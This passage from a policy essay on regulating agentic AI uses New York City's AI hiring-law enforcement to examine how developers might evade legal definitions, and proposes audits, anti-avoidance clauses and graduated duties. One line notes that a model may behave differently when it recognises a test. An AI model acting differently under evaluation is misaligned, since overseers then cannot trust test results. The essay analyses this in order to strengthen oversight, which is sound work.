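Employers could also choose which audits to reveal. Regulators often treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. But in a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could help someone sue under federal discrimination law, so employers with the lowest ratios had the strongest reason to decide that they were exempt.

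A few employers reacted differently. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its software was not covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This is a real change in conduct, but it does not help applicants in other places.

#### The state audit and what followed

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

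According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 employers had already published audits. The comparison therefore does not cover employers who had decided that the law did not apply to them, where evasion would be hardest to see.

The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including demonstrations of the software and better handling of complaints. It refused to look routinely for violations that nobody had complained about, saying it lacked the resources. Wright and colleagues had written that the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that the law did allow this. The auditors' reading is more convincing, because the department cited its budget rather than a lack of legal power.

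Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, told companies to expect the department to act more aggressively, with more money and staff, under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. This forecast concerns the department's work in general and doesn't show that it has begun to check which employers wrongly consider themselves exempt. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

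The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that the comptroller had found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That number does not show how many tools went unreported.

### How agents could escape a definition

Hiring software could fall outside New York's definition if an employer nominally gave a human a larger role. Similarly, an agent's developer could add a "Continue" button as a nominal approval step and argue that the product never acts without a person. SB 1106's exclusion for systems that only respond to direct prompts and lack network or shell access might have encouraged such arguments.

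The rewritten criterion A already prevents developers from evading it with one click that approves everything. But it requires eight actions without approval, so a developer could avoid it by making the product pause for approval after every seventh action. A developer could also put 50 operations into one script and count the script as a single action. Assessors should count the operations inside the script and check whether people really consider what they approve. A worker who approves 400 actions in an hour spends an average of nine seconds at most on each. That may be enough time to check a calendar entry but not a change to a company's database.

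A company could also avoid the criteria by dividing its product among subsidiaries. One could sell the planning agent from the earlier shopping example, another the search agent and a third the payment agent. Assessing the three agents as one product would prevent most of this evasion, but the companies might then ask customers to connect the parts themselves. The law could also treat parts as one product if companies design, price or advertise them for use together.

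Third-party tools are harder to handle because the developer may have good reasons for leaving them out. Suppose a developer sells an agent with no tools, and a customer connects it to a bank account through another company's software. The agent could not make payments when it was delivered, so it does not meet criterion C. Ignoring such connections would give every developer a reason to ship agents without tools, but counting every possible connection would make developers responsible for things they could not foresee. A reasonable compromise is to count the tools that the developer advertises, tests or helps customers connect, and to make the business that connects any other tool responsible for it.

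A business that takes over a duty from the developer needs enough information to carry it out. Local Law 144 put its duties on employers, though most lease their software from vendors. Neither the employers nor their auditors usually have access to the software's training data or inner workings. A law on agents should therefore require the developer to share test results and logs with any customer that takes over a duty.

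Some companies will seek the label rather than avoid it. O'Shaughnessy notes that vendors market some products as AI although their own engineers would call them "classic statistical methods". Vendors can use the word "agent" in the same way, so the definition should not depend on what they call a product, and misleading labels should be left to advertising law. If customers came to see a licence for agentic AI as proof of quality, vendors would be more tempted to claim the label, and one might add a trivial feature to qualify.

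A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean test result should not outweigh logs of ordinary use that show the opposite.

### Making criteria expensive to fake

The best defence against evasion is to base the criteria on features that a developer cannot remove without making the product safer or much less useful. The power to make payments is a good example. Memory is a poor criterion for most duties, because a developer could delete the stored memory and have the customer's database return the same information at the start of each session.

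Geruso recommended giving less weight in Medicare to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, according to the University of Texas at Austin. But some easily manipulated signs are also informative, and giving them less weight loses information. Psychiatrists cannot diagnose PTSD without asking about nightmares and fear, even though patients can easily invent them. Similarly, a law on unattended agents cannot ignore human approval just because developers can fake it.

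Psychologists partly address this problem by looking for signs of faking as well as signs of illness. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* explains that people who pretend to be ill tend to report too many symptoms, including ones that real patients rarely have. Questions about rare symptoms separate the two groups well, though less well when researchers have educated the fakers beforehand. An assessor of AI could look for patterns that real supervision rarely produces, such as 10,000 approvals without a refusal. Developers would learn about this check and could arrange occasional refusals, so regulators should keep the exact checks confidential and change them from time to time.

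Evidence from several sources also makes faking harder, if the developer does not control all of it. A developer can edit its own logs, but a payment company's records would show what the agent bought, and customers could say whether anyone was watching it. For a cheap product with few users, collecting this evidence may cost more than the duty is worth. A regulator could start with the developer's evidence and seek outside records only for products near the cut-off or in random checks.

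### Clauses against avoidance

Tax laws often let officials disregard an artificial arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A law on agentic AI could similarly require assessors to ignore a change, such as adding an approval step, splitting a product or removing a feature, if it serves mainly to escape the definition and does not materially reduce the risk. The second condition protects a developer who makes a product safer in order to avoid a duty.

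Such a clause would work well against the "Continue" button and the three subsidiaries. The A800 would have been a harder case. Nvidia clearly designed it around the rule, but its slower connections did make it less useful for training large models, and people could argue for years about whether the difference was material. Changing the criterion was a better solution there.

The clause also makes the law less predictable, because a developer can meet every written condition for exemption and still be denied it. That seems acceptable for licensing if the developer can ask for a ruling before launch. Imprisoning someone under such a clause would be unfair, so a criminal ban should rely on its written criteria alone.

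### Who checks, and whom they check

Local Law 144 required independent auditors, but an employer hired one only after deciding that the law applied to it. Outside assessors are much more useful if they also check that first decision. The rules could require a developer that claims an exemption to file a short signed statement listing the criteria its product does not meet and the evidence for each. The regulator would then know who had claimed to be exempt, information that New York lacked.

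An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both companies and outside auditors had reported false data. An auditor that a developer can replace next year has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, though it would then have to judge their competence.

Checking every exemption would be expensive, but random audits can deter false claims and measure how common they are. Suppose 1,000 products claim an exemption and the regulator audits 100 at random. If eight do not qualify for it, the best estimate is that about 80 of the 1,000 do not, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 150. Complaints could not provide such an estimate, because people complain only about the products they notice.

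How well audits deter evasion depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the fine. Under Local Law 144, an employer can be fined at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. Suppose falsely claiming an exemption saves it $50,000. Lying stops being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds 50,000 / 547,500, or about 9%. Auditing one employer in ten each year would be enough if auditors caught every violation and always imposed the maximum fine.

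Reviewers might catch far fewer violations. The city found one problem where the state found at least 17. The state's findings were only potential violations, but they suggest how much a superficial review can miss. If reviewers catch one violation in 17, an employer reviewed every year can expect to pay only about $32,000, less than it saves by lying. Reviewing a few companies carefully would deter more lying than reviewing all of them poorly.

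### Duties that rise gradually

When all duties begin at a single cut-off, developers whose products barely qualify gain the most from evasion. Suppose the duties cost €600,000 a year in total and begin at three criteria. A developer whose product meets exactly three saves the full €600,000 by removing a feature so that the product meets only two. If the duties instead cost €200,000 at two criteria, €400,000 at three and €600,000 at four, meeting one fewer criterion saves at most €200,000. A developer who would lose €300,000 a year in sales by removing the feature would remove it under the first scheme but keep it under the second.

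The gradual scheme has drawbacks. Developers whose products meet two criteria now have a duty they previously avoided, and there are three boundaries to dispute instead of one. Each step also has to make sense as a safety rule. Incident reporting might begin at two criteria, outside testing at three and a licence at four, but a legislature should not invent an intermediate duty just to make compliance costs rise more evenly. Some duties, such as a ban, cannot be imposed gradually. The reward for staying just outside a ban can be as large as the whole value of the product, so legislatures should reserve the most thorough audits for products whose developers claim they fall just outside one.
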